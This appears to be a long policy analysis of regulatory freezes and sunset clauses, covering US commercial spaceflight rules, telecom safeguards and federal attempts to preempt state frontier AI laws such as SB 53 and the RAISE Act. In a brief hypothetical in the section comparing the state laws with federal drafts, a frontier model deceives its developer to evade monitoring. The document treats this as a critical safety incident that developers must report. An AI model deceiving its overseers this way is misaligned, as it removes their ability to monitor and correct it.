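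The only fatal accident happened in October 2014, when SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight, killing one pilot and injuring the other. By November 2026, no tourist or government astronaut had died on an American commercial spaceflight.

Defenders of the freeze can point out that it did not prevent the FAA from making a rule after the accident. The exception for deaths and injuries applied, so the FAA could have regulated whatever had gone wrong. It made no rule, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which led the investigation, did not recommend any new regulations. Companies also have their own reasons to be careful, since a tourist's death could ruin a business and bring on the regulation it wants to avoid.

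The other reading is that there have been too few flights to show that spaceflight is safe. The Congressional Research Service counted 51 licensed or permitted missions by May 2025. Of these, 36 were suborbital, and one of them, a test with no passengers, ended in a fatal catastrophic failure, a rate of 2.78 percent. The other 15 were orbital and had no such failure. US airlines had fewer than 0.15 accidents per 100,000 scheduled flights in 2023, though nobody expects a new rocket to match an airliner.

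Fifteen successful flights are weak evidence that a spacecraft is safe. Even if each flight had a 5 percent chance of catastrophic failure, the chance of completing 15 without one would be 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 percent.

NASA requires companies that carry its astronauts to show that their design has no more than a 1 in 270 risk of losing the crew. To show this from flights alone, with 95 percent confidence, a company would need about 800 flights without a loss, the point at which (269/270)ⁿ falls below 0.05 for *n* flights. At a dozen flights a year, that would take more than 60 years.

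NASA asks for an engineering estimate that combines the chances of failure in each part of the spacecraft, rather than waiting for 800 flights. A regulator could use the same method instead of writing rules blindly or waiting decades for statistics. NASA's requirements may also explain some of the good orbital record, because SpaceX carries both NASA astronauts and private customers. If so, the record partly reflects the effect of a demanding safety standard and does not show how safe the flights would have been without one. Suborbital tourist flights fall outside NASA's crew programme.

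Even what counts as part of the record is open to dispute. COMSTAC recommended that the FAA and the companies evaluate mishaps together to decide which mishaps are relevant to the safety of people on board. This could keep irrelevant failures, such as a fault in a part that crewed vehicles do not use, out of the statistics, but it would also give companies a say in which of their failures count.

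The freeze has therefore done no visible harm to passengers so far, but it has not had a serious test. There are also few passengers, they choose to fly, and the company must warn them of the danger in writing. An accident on board would mainly hurt them, and the FAA can already regulate to protect everyone else. Congress might reasonably keep such a freeze in place longer than one that exposed bystanders to a risk they never agreed to.

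### The gap after the freeze ends

Protection would not begin as soon as the freeze ended. In 2023 the FAA estimated that a final rule would take about five years from the start of the advisory committee's work and would take effect some time later. In 2024, before the latest extension, the FAA expected rules to take effect around April 2028.

Under the current law, the FAA cannot propose a rule until January 2028. The committee has already reported, so the FAA might save the 18 months it had set aside for that stage and issue a final rule in mid-2031, three and a half years after that date. If it had to begin again with a new committee, its own estimate would put the final rule in early 2033. A three-year extension could leave passengers without these rules for three to five years longer than the FAA had planned. The FAA's history with drones suggests that its estimates can be optimistic.

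An agency can shorten this gap by preparing while the freeze is in force. The FAA did some of this when it updated its voluntary recommended practices for protecting people on board. It has since lost some of its means of preparing. It ended COMSTAC in 2025, and the rulemaking committee closed after reporting, so the industry no longer has a formal body through which to advise the FAA. In April 2025 the head of the FAA's space office was also reportedly about to leave under a government resignation programme.

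A serious accident could shorten the gap in a worse way. The Congressional Research Service notes that one might push Congress and the FAA to regulate quickly, whether or not they were ready. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996 after a high-profile airline accident, leaving it the duty to make aviation safe. The FAA still has both duties for commercial space. Rules written in the months after a disaster would have to rely on whatever standards and data existed by then, and the FAA and RAND both found those incomplete.

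### Will Congress extend the freeze again?

Members of Congress have already tried to extend the freeze past 2028. One bill from the 2023–2024 session would have kept it in place until October 2031, and another would have extended it for five years from the day the bill became law. Neither passed in that form.

There was no obvious new attempt to extend the spaceflight freeze by late 2026. The Congressional Research Service's overview, updated on November 17, says that Congress may extend the freeze or let it lapse, and mentions no pending bill to do either. Akin Gump's *Space Legislation Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of space bills up to April 16, describes none of them as an extension, although its one- or two-line summaries could leave out a minor provision. Meanwhile, the FAA is working on other space rules. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, reports proposals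 on flight aborts and re-entry risks, with a broader overhaul of launch licensing planned for 2027.

The lack of a bill is weak evidence that the freeze will end on time. Congress passed the last extension in a defence bill a few weeks before the deadline, and it will pass at least one more such bill before January 2028.

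## Do sunset clauses make lawmakers think again?

The freezes on internet taxes and spaceflight rules both had end dates, and Congress kept postponing them. Supporters of sunset clauses hope that legislators who must vote on a law again will instead ask whether it worked, using evidence that nobody had the first time.

### Who has to pass the bill

A bill in Congress has to get through committees, pass both houses and get the president's signature, and it can fail at any of these stages. Suppose a law requires AI developers to report serious accidents. If the law is permanent, its opponents must get a repeal through every stage. A sunset clause shifts that burden to the law's supporters, who must get a renewal through every stage, while opponents need to stop it at only one.

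If a rule freeze has a sunset clause, its supporters must persuade Congress to renew it. When Congress does nothing, the accident-reporting law expires and stops protecting people, whereas the expiry of a freeze gives states or agencies back the power to protect them. Someone who wants to keep safety rules possible therefore has reason to welcome a sunset clause on a freeze and to be wary of one on a safety rule.

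In 1994, Congress passed a ban on certain assault weapons with a ten-year limit. Proposals to make the ban permanent failed, and it lapsed in 2004 without Congress voting to repeal it.

A safety rule also stops applying as soon as it lapses, but a regulator may need years to write new rules after a freeze ends, as the FAA expected for spaceflight.

### Learning and easier passage

The US Constitution contains an early version of the idea by limiting army funding to two years at a time. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) recounts Alexander Hamilton's argument that the limit would make Congress keep debating whether the country needed an army, and that each debate would give the opposition a chance to alert the public.

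Gersen thinks temporary laws are most useful when legislators are likely to get their first decision wrong. When they vote on renewal, they have more information, and any panic that produced the law may have faded. Lobbyists also have more reason to be honest if they will need the same legislators again in a few years. Start-up investors similarly provide money in stages and keep the right to stop.

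A temporary law is usually easier to pass, since doubters know they will get another chance to block it. This may be the best argument for a sunset clause in a frontier AI law, because a five-year rule protects more people than a permanent one that never passes. But Gersen warns that legislators may examine a bill less carefully if they think it is temporary.

Gersen expects opponents of a three-year law to save their effort for the renewal, but opponents of a ten-year law may fight it as though it were permanent. Companies may also respond differently to a temporary rule, which makes its results less reliable as evidence of how a permanent one would work. An AI developer might decline to build a testing department for a rule that ends in two years, for example, and a reviewer could then wrongly conclude that the rule achieves little.

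Better information does not guarantee a better decision. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no influence on whom employers hired. But it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. Gersen found that Congress debated some renewals intensely and changed only the expiry date in others, but he had no comprehensive study showing which was more common.

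### Lobbying at every renewal

*Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) argues that repeated expiry mainly benefits lobbyists and the politicians they support. A legislator can threaten to repeal a permanent tax break, but the threat is weak because repeal is difficult. If the tax break is due to expire, the companies that benefit have to ask legislators to renew it each time.

Kysar quotes a lobbyist who said that a client with a temporary tax provision "will help pay the mortgage". A member of Congress, asked why such provisions were not permanent, replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" Congress had been renewing a research tax credit for nearly three decades when President Obama proposed making it permanent. Senate Republicans wrote back asking for an extension instead. These are anecdotes, but they fit the incentives Kysar describes.

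She also doubts that legislators need a sunset clause to correct mistakes, because they can amend a permanent law at any time. Her example is a ban on HIV-positive foreigners entering the United States, which Congress wrote into law in 1993 and removed in 2008. That correction took 15 years, so the example does not support her argument very well. She has a stronger objection to Gersen's point about panic, which is that people often underreact to a danger they are used to, as they did with lead, asbestos and cigarettes. If voters care too little about a risk, a sunset clause gives them another chance to drop a rule they need.

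Fagan and Faure (2011) reply in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation* that Kysar's argument is compelling for taxes but applied too broadly. Kysar makes a weaker case against temporary laws in emergencies and experiments, so her position is closer to Gersen's than the titles of their papers suggest.

Her argument implies that lobbying tends to prolong a freeze on AI rules and end a safety rule, even if both have the same end date. A freeze resembles a tax break, because a few rich companies benefit and can pay for a campaign to renew it. The benefits of a safety rule are spread over millions of people, most of whom will never hear that it is about to expire.

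### Sunsets as experiments

Sofia Ranchordás, a law professor based in the Netherlands, wants some temporary laws to work more like scientific trials. In *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy* (Ranchordás, 2015), she proposes experimental rules that apply to a limited group for a limited time, so that a regulator can compare the group with people outside it. An evaluation then informs the decision to extend, change or drop the rule.

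The trial has to last long enough to produce results. American tax credits for wind power came up for renewal every three years, but a wind farm takes three to seven years to develop. Investors could not know whether the credit would still exist when their projects were finished, which slowed long-term investment.

Ranchordás also discusses "sunrise clauses", which bring a rule into force only after a set date and once certain conditions exist. A legislature could, for example, pass testing duties that begin when AI models reach a specified level of capability. Companies would have time to prepare, and legislators would not need to pass a new law in the middle of a crisis. Someone would still have to decide when a model had reached that level.

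Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, finds that governments often design experimental rules too poorly to show whether the rule or something else caused the results. She also worries that calling a law an experiment can make a political choice look objective. Frontier AI rules would be hard to test even with a good design, because there are few developers and they sell the same models almost everywhere, which leaves no obvious comparison group.

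### The telephone safeguards

Section 272 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 is a useful test because Congress set an expiry date, ordered audits and let a regulator extend the rule. The Bell companies, which came out of the break-up of AT&T's telephone monopoly, controlled the local networks that long-distance companies needed to reach their customers. A court settlement had kept the Bell companies out of the long-distance business because they could have favoured their own service over competitors'.

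The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let the regional Bell telephone companies offer long-distance service in their home regions, one state at a time, with the approval of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Section 272 required them to run long distance through a separate company with its own books and officers, and to hire an independent auditor every two years. Under the U.S. Code, most of these safeguards end three years after a company wins approval "unless the Commission extends such 3-year period by rule or order".

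The three-year limit was a political compromise. According to *AT&T Corp v. FCC* (2004), a decision by the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court, the House bill would have ended the separate-company requirement after 18 months and given the FCC no power to extend it. The Senate bill had no end date but would have let the FCC grant exceptions. Negotiators settled on three years and let the FCC extend the requirement.

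New York reached the deadline first. Verizon had won approval there in December 1999, and the FCC asked for comments on the safeguards in May 2002. AT&T, which by then competed with Verizon in long distance, wanted to keep them for at least three more years. On December 23, 2002, the FCC announced that the safeguards had expired.

The *Joint Statement of Commissioners Michael J. Copps and Jonathan S. Adelstein* (2003) complained that the FCC had allowed the expiry "without a crumb of analysis". It pointed out that the FCC had not addressed the New York regulator's concern that expiry was premature. The FCC had not considered the audit either, and dealt with the results more than seven months later, when it proposed to fine Verizon.

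AT&T sued, arguing that the FCC should have explained itself. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the FCC had made no decision it needed to justify, because Congress had ended the safeguards. In 1975, the same court was stricter with an energy regulator that kept extending an experiment with gas payments. It sent that case back because the regulator had not properly analysed the results. An agency may therefore have to defend its reasoning in court if it extends a temporary measure, but it can let a safeguard lapse without giving reasons.

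The FCC never extended the safeguards in any state, and by December 2006 they had expired in all the Bell companies' territories. The companies still kept almost all their long-distance business in separate affiliates, according to an FCC summary. Without an affiliate, they would have faced price regulation under other FCC rules. Those rules make it hard to tell how much harm the expiry alone would have caused.

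The FCC published its analysis in August 2007, more than four and a half years after the New York expiry. According to the summary in the Federal Register (2007), the Bell companies could not raise long-distance prices on their own, but they had not shown that they lacked the power to raise competitors' costs through their local networks. The FCC still chose not to restore the old safeguards because it concluded that duplicate staff and separate operations were expensive, and that lighter, targeted rules would be enough.

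That may have been the right policy, but the safeguards ended because the deadline passed, and the FCC used the evidence only in choosing what replaced them. It could have extended section 272 for a year or two while it finished its work.

### Three decades of satellite licences

Satellite television followed a different course. In 1988 Congress created a temporary copyright licence that let satellite companies carry distant broadcast stations to homes that could not receive a local station's signal. The companies paid a fee set under the law instead of negotiating with every copyright owner. Congress renewed the licence in 1994, 1999, 2004, 2010 and 2014.

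Congress used these renewals to change the law as well as extend it. In 1999, for example, it added a permanent licence for carrying local stations to viewers in their own area. As satellite companies carried more local stations, fewer homes needed distant ones. The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, had recommended phasing out the distant-station licence by 2011, but Congress renewed it in 2014.

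In December 2019 Congress largely settled the matter in a year-end spending package. It permanently kept a narrow version of the licence, mainly for viewers such as truck drivers and owners of recreational vehicles, and required companies using it to offer local stations in every American television market. Evidence for a phase-out had been available for at least eight years. The deadline forced a decision, but Congress was able to act on that evidence only once the market had changed and few customers stood to lose their channels.

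### The cybersecurity law that lapsed in a shutdown

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to warn each other and the government about hacking. A bank that discovers malicious software can share the technical details and be protected from certain lawsuits and from antitrust claims. The Act also limits the release of this information under public records laws. Congress set the law to expire on September 30, 2025.

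Ten years was long enough to learn how well the Act worked, and it required inspectors general to report on it every two years. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported a steep fall in the use of the department's automated system for sharing threat information. The report should have prompted a debate about how to improve the system.

Members of both parties supported a long renewal, and a House committee approved a bill to update the law. But Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, opposed a simple extension. He wanted new limits on the federal cybersecurity agency to protect free speech. The agency is separate from the Act, though both are called CISA. The Act expired just as a government shutdown began.

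Companies could still share warnings during the gap, but the Act protected only what they had shared before it lapsed. Company lawyers had to judge whether other laws made new sharing safe. The law that ended the shutdown on November 12, 2025, revived the Act until January 30, 2026, and another spending law then extended it to September 30, 2026.

Neither extension settled how the Act should change. The original date, September 30, was also poorly chosen, because the federal budget year ends that day and Congress is often fighting over spending then. The 2026 extension used the same day.

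### Sunset and review clauses in AI laws

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on May 1, 2024, and was set to expire one year later. It required some businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI and created a state office to study the technology and advise the legislature.

Legislators reconsidered the law in early 2025, extending it to July 2027 and narrowing its disclosure duties. Professionals such as doctors now had to volunteer the information only in high-risk interactions, and other businesses had to disclose only if a customer clearly asked. The legislature also passed protections for users of mental-health chatbots, a subject the AI office had studied.

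This is a better result than the FCC's silence in New York, and an office with a duty to study AI probably helped. But legislators had less than a year of experience when they voted, which was too little to show whether the original disclosures had helped customers. The work on chatbots is better evidence of learning than the narrower disclosure duty, because companies would have welcomed the narrower duty whatever the evidence showed. Utah's law also deals mainly with how businesses use AI, so it is weak evidence of how a review of frontier safety rules would go.

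California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires a yearly review but has no sunset clause. Starting in 2027, the state's technology department must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, which gives reviewers some data. If the legislature ignores the advice, the safety duties continue. The EU's AI Act likewise requires the European Commission to evaluate it periodically while it stays in force. In Congress, the Obernolte and Trahan draft would displace state laws for only three years.

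A safety rule with a review date but no expiry date cannot lapse by accident, but legislators can easily ignore the review. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt summarises a 2025 study of American states that he wrote with T. Jones. They found that sunsets work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. Sunsets on whole agencies were associated with the most consistent gains, while those on individual rules helped only when there was genuine legislative oversight. The study concerns economic effects, so it does not settle whether the threat of expiry is worth the risk of losing a safety rule.

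### Making the review real

A law can reduce that risk by naming an evaluator and requiring its report well before the end date. The FCC had an auditor's report on Verizon but had no duty to consider it in time. The evaluator also needs staff, access to company records and some independence from the people who wrote the law.

Data collection has to begin when the law takes effect. For a frontier AI rule, the data could include test results, accidents, near misses and the cost of compliance. Near misses matter most, because there will be few accidents to count if the rule works.

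The end date should fall at a time when Congress can vote on renewing the law separately from other bills. A date in spring, with the evaluation due the previous autumn, would avoid both the September budget deadline and the usual December spending package. No law can stop a later Congress from putting a renewal in a larger bill, but a spring date would give it less reason to.

Legislators can also choose what happens if they miss the date. The D.C. Circuit noted that two other telecommunications provisions expire only when the FCC finds that certain criteria are met. A frontier safety rule could similarly stay in force until an agency finds that it is no longer needed. The agency might never decide, so the law would need to set a deadline for a published decision. For a rule freeze, the safer default is a fixed end date that no agency can extend.

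## What would a freeze on state AI laws have stopped?

Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* traces the idea of freezing AI rules to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He proposed it in May 2024, when American lawmakers had introduced more than 700 federal and state AI measures. Congress and the White House have since tried several ways to stop or override state AI laws, but by December 2026 none had produced a federal statute.

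### The learning period

*Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (Thierer, 2024) gave Congress two reasons for a freeze, which Thierer called a learning period. It would leave room for new kinds of AI, especially from small firms and open-source developers, since early rules could destroy their businesses. It would also give policymakers and technical experts time to find out which problems are real.

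Thierer's freeze would have applied to the federal government as well as the states. It would have blocked any new general AI regulator, licensing scheme or open-ended liability, and overridden state rules that interfered with a national market. Existing laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, would have stayed in force, and lawmakers could still have used lighter measures such as transparency. He also wanted federal departments to study how their existing rules already applied to AI.

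In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) proposed a freeze that would, "at a minimum", restrict state efforts to regulate the power or capabilities of frontier models. His main example was SB 1047, a California bill on the largest models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He also mentioned similar bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts.

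### From a freeze to a federal standard

The Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules* quotes the ten-year provision in the House budget bill of May 2025. The provision covered any state law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could have passed such laws but not enforced them.

In *AI Federalism*, a blog post for the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), Bullock (2025) describes how supporters then softened the proposal by renaming it a "temporary pause", tying it to new broadband money and cutting it from ten years to five. On July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. In November, congressional Republicans tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Bullock describes as one that Congress must pass.

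President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement that existing federal law already overrides parts of some state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

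By 2026, members of Congress were offering federal rules in exchange for preemption. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft that would have required audits of large frontier developers every six months. IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that the draft relied on private auditors and gave no federal agency the power to block a model's release. A safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

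In July, the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill's preemption clause targets the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

| Text | State laws it targets | Main exceptions | Length | What replaces state law |
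|---|---|---|---|---|
| House provision, May 2025 | Any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | General laws and laws that make AI easier to use | 10 years | Nothing |
| Senate version, June 2025 | Similar laws, with the restriction tied to broadband money | General laws, among others | 10 years, later cut to 5 | Nothing |
| House draft, June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models | General laws and rules on use after release | 3 years | Published safety plans, incident reports and audits |
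| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports | General laws, rules for businesses and people using AI, protections for minors and state purchasing | No end date in Trahan's summary | Similar duties, plus emergency orders |

Some senators also wanted to pair preemption with federal rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to Mondaq's *The Trump America AI Act*. News reports in September 2026 described another Senate draft that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block models.

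Companies that support preemption to escape California's rules could end up with stricter federal ones. Fu and Phillips-Robins warned in 2025 that federal control does not guarantee lighter regulation. They cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration, which critics accuse of slowing innovation.

### What California and New York require

California enacted its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, less than three months after the Senate rejected the freeze. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place their heaviest duties on large developers.

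Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these laws with the June draft. The two states have most of their requirements in common:

- Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It has to explain how they judge those risks, reduce them and protect a model's weights from theft.
- Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, covering its intended uses, its restrictions and their assessment of its risks.
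- Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours.

California also protects employees who report dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so inside the company. New York requires large developers to keep ownership information on file with the state. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

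Neither law sets a level of safety that a model must reach before release. The New York bill originally barred releases that posed an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or costly incidents, but the state dropped that ban from the final law. Under a freeze, the public would mainly have lost information about frontier models, and states would have lost the power to punish companies for withholding it.

### Which texts would have blocked the two laws?

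The House provision would have blocked both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because they single out AI developers and so fall outside its exception for general laws. The president signed the budget bill on July 4, 2025, so a ten-year freeze would have lasted until July 2035. Companies could still have published safety plans voluntarily, but no state could have fined them for leaving out something important. California legislators might also have seen little point in passing SB 53 if nobody could enforce it.

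The later Senate version would have blocked the laws until mid-2030 in states that accepted the new broadband money. California and New York could perhaps have kept their laws by refusing the money, but people disagreed about whether the wording allowed that.

The executive order leaves both laws in force unless a court strikes them down, and no court had done so by late November 2026. But lawsuits can influence a state before a judge rules. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker law before a court decided either case. Colorado's governor already had doubts about the original law, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason.

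The June 2026 draft would have displaced both laws for three years but put most of their requirements into federal law. It would have added the audits, which neither state requires, but left out New York's 72-hour deadline and ownership filings and the anonymous reporting channel that California requires. It would have covered only developers with revenue above $50 million.

If a developer discovers that a model has deceived it to evade monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, both state laws count this as a critical safety incident that the developer must report. Under the House freeze, neither state could have enforced that duty. The June draft's definition left out this kind of deception, so the developer might not have had to report the incident to anyone. A month later, the FRONTIER Act restored this kind of deception to the definition. It also includes the theft of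 a model's weights even if no harm has followed, whereas the state laws generally require actual harm.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas it covers. Trahan's summary makes clear that the clause is also aimed at the existing California and New York laws, although the word "new" could suggest that they survive.

The federal replacement might also arrive late. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the government 180 days to write the rules for licensing independent assessors. The largest developers would then have at least a year after the first assessor was licensed to hire one. If preemption began immediately, Illinois could lose the independent audits in its own law well before the new assessments started.

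The bill would also limit federal power. No official, including the president, could use another law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless that law expressly referred to the new emergency power. This would protect companies from improvised orders. But an order under the new power would require a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. If the new power proved too narrow, officials would have to ask Congress for another.

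### Did state laws bring federal rules closer?

People who wanted federal AI rules disagreed about whether a freeze would help get them passed. A commentary from AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that a freeze would increase the pressure on Congress, because members could no longer avoid hard decisions by pointing to what the states are doing. Bullock expects the opposite, because companies already free of state laws would have little reason to accept federal rules in exchange.

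The history Fu and Phillips-Robins describe mostly supports Bullock. Food companies, like car makers, asked for national rules once several states threatened to write their own. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that replaced it with a much weaker standard. No other state had such a law in force, but about half had bills or ballot measures pending.

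The Vermont case also shows that a federal rule can come sooner but be weaker. A weaker rule was probably reasonable for food labels, since most experts thought genetically modified food posed no additional risk. It would be less reassuring if Congress used one to replace a state law against a serious danger.

Accidents have been the other main route to federal regulation. Congress created a national aviation regulator in 1958 after a series of collisions between military and civilian aircraft, and a partial meltdown in Michigan in 1966 added to the pressure for a new nuclear regulator. If a freeze removed the pressure from state laws, Congress might not act on AI until something went badly wrong.

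So far, the AI record fits this pattern. The 2025 freeze offered no federal rules. A year later, after California and New York had passed their laws, members of both parties proposed the FRONTIER Act, a federal version that closely followed them. The state laws had given Congress a model to copy and companies a reason to bargain. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, praised the bill for offering uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork".

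AI also became much more capable during that year, and supporters of preemption had learned from the 99–1 vote that they could not pass a freeze on its own. Congress has still not enacted any of these rules, so the states' freedom to act has produced better bills but no federal protection. AEI's prediction remains untested because no freeze took effect.

### How long is ten years in AI?

Bullock thinks even three years of preemption may be too long. Three years before he wrote, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. He suggests preempting narrowly defined kinds of state law for two years.

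AI has changed quickly since the Senate vote. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. If Congress had passed the ten-year freeze, more than eight and a half years of it would still have remained at that point, or more than three and a half years of the five-year version.

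The index measures useful work, so it does not show that AI became 16 times more dangerous. But an agent that can complete a freelance software project alone raises different safety questions from one that almost always fails, and legislators who voted on a freeze in 2025 could not have known which questions they were putting off.

Fast progress also makes early rules obsolete, as a supporter of the freeze could point out, and this is a good argument against detailed technical requirements. But a state can amend an outdated law at its next session, while only Congress could have ended the freeze early.

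### Conflicting laws and small firms

Thierer counted more than 900 AI bills in the United States by the end of March 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. Many of them defined artificial intelligence differently. A large company can pay lawyers to sort out the differences more easily than a start-up can. Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony*, quoted the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful". The technology trade group CCIA was still arguing for a single national rulebook in November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

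Most bills never become law, though. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, many of them on narrow subjects. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and seventeen regulated AI in political advertising. Other laws set up study groups or funded research. Only Colorado passed a broad law with significant duties for developers.

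The argument about small firms is much stronger for a law like Colorado's than for SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Colorado's original law covered AI used for important decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and health care, so it could affect a small company selling software to employers. A start-up that builds an app on another company's frontier model generally has no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Thierer's minimum target was therefore the kind of state law that burdens small firms least.

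Frontier developers could still face conflicting duties if more states passed different versions of these laws. California and New York already set different reporting deadlines, but a company can satisfy both by meeting the shorter one. Duties would conflict if one state required something that another prohibited, or if several states demanded separate audits by different methods. Illinois's audit requirement makes the audit problem more likely than it was in 2025.

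### Interstate commerce

A frontier model is the same product in every state, so one state's rules can affect people everywhere. A California law on how companies train models, for example, could also affect customers in Texas. Thierer objected to SB 1047 partly because it would have regulated activity outside California, which he thought raised constitutional problems.

Supporters of state laws often accept much of this argument. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for federal regulation is strongest for model development, because training a model costs a great deal, serving each extra customer costs relatively little, and the federal government can hire specialists more easily than the states. Bullock agrees that the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development.

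The disagreement is about whether Congress should block state laws before it passes federal rules. States lose little by giving up their own laws if good federal rules replace them. But if Congress blocks state laws first and promises to write federal rules later, the public has no specific protection in the meantime, and a later Congress need not keep that promise.

### States as testing grounds

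When states try different rules, Congress can see which ones work. Bullock argues that a freeze would stop Congress, courts and the public from learning this way. Bad state laws can also be informative. Colorado's law won support for federal preemption before it took effect, because critics found it burdensome and hard to follow.

Comparing accident rates between states would reveal little, because developers sell the same frontier models nationwide, but state laws can still show whether a requirement is practical. If SB 53's incident reports are vague or useless, Congress can write a better definition. The June draft's idea of licensed auditors also followed earlier work in the states. Illinois legislators had passed an audit requirement, and Virginia had ordered a study of independent verification after considering its own licensing system.

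Bullock accepts that premature rules can lock in a poor approach, and that this strengthens the case for acting early against bad state laws. This risk seems modest for laws that mainly require companies to publish and report information, since developers can still choose how to make a model safe.

### Existing law as a backstop

Thierer wants AI to be subject to law, and he lists the power to recall dangerous products, ordinary lawsuits, and laws against deceptive business practices and discrimination. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, he points out that even under the ten-year freeze, states could have passed new rules that treated all technologies alike.

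These laws can deal with many familiar harms, such as a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that gives false information about a product. But a state could hardly use a law that also covers ordinary software to require reports of a model evading its monitoring.

A freeze that blocked SB 53 would also have undercut Thierer's second reason for a freeze, because the incident reports SB 53 requires help officials learn which problems are real. Thierer's 2024 proposal left room for transparency measures, so Congress could have written a freeze that exempted them. For example, it could have blocked state licensing and liability schemes for two years while requiring developers to report incidents to a federal office.

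### Preempting state law step by step

Bullock instead proposes that Congress override narrow groups of state laws after it has decided how to regulate the same subject. He compares AI to electricity, which first powered American homes in the 1880s. Cities regulated it at first, and states began to take over in 1907. Congress gave a federal agency authority over interstate electricity sales in 1935, after courts had struck down state attempts to control them, but states still license electricians.

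In the 1880s, nobody could have drawn those boundaries, because power stations could only serve customers within a few miles. A freeze on state electricity laws, like the one on state AI laws in the 2025 House bill, would have left the federal government to license electricians and deal with local blackouts.

Congress has sometimes removed state rules without adding federal ones. By 1978, it had decades of experience with airlines and had decided that competition would work better than regulation. That year it barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and cut back federal control of the same things, though states kept their laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and much else. In 2025, most supporters of the AI freeze said that federal rules would come later, so they were not claiming that frontier AI needed no rules.

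Bullock suggests that preemption should be about as broad as the federal policy that comes with it. A federal law on transparency for frontier models could override the transparency rules in SB 53, but it should not override state laws on self-driving cars. By this standard, the 2026 bills are a large improvement on the freeze.

The June draft was still somewhat too broad. Its federal safety duties covered frontier models, but it would have overridden state laws on the development of any AI model. The Future of Privacy Forum also points out that development and use are hard to separate. A state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but a court might strike down a requirement to train those chatbots differently.

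The FRONTIER Act matches preemption more closely to the federal rules. But if the preemption clause has no end date, states could not strengthen their rules in the three areas even if the federal ones became outdated. The government could update some requirements through regulation, and Congress could amend the law, but the federal rules would stay the same unless one of them acted. Putting an end date on only the preemption clause would let states step in if neither did.

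### After the 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no progress on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on July 23. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so the act's sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

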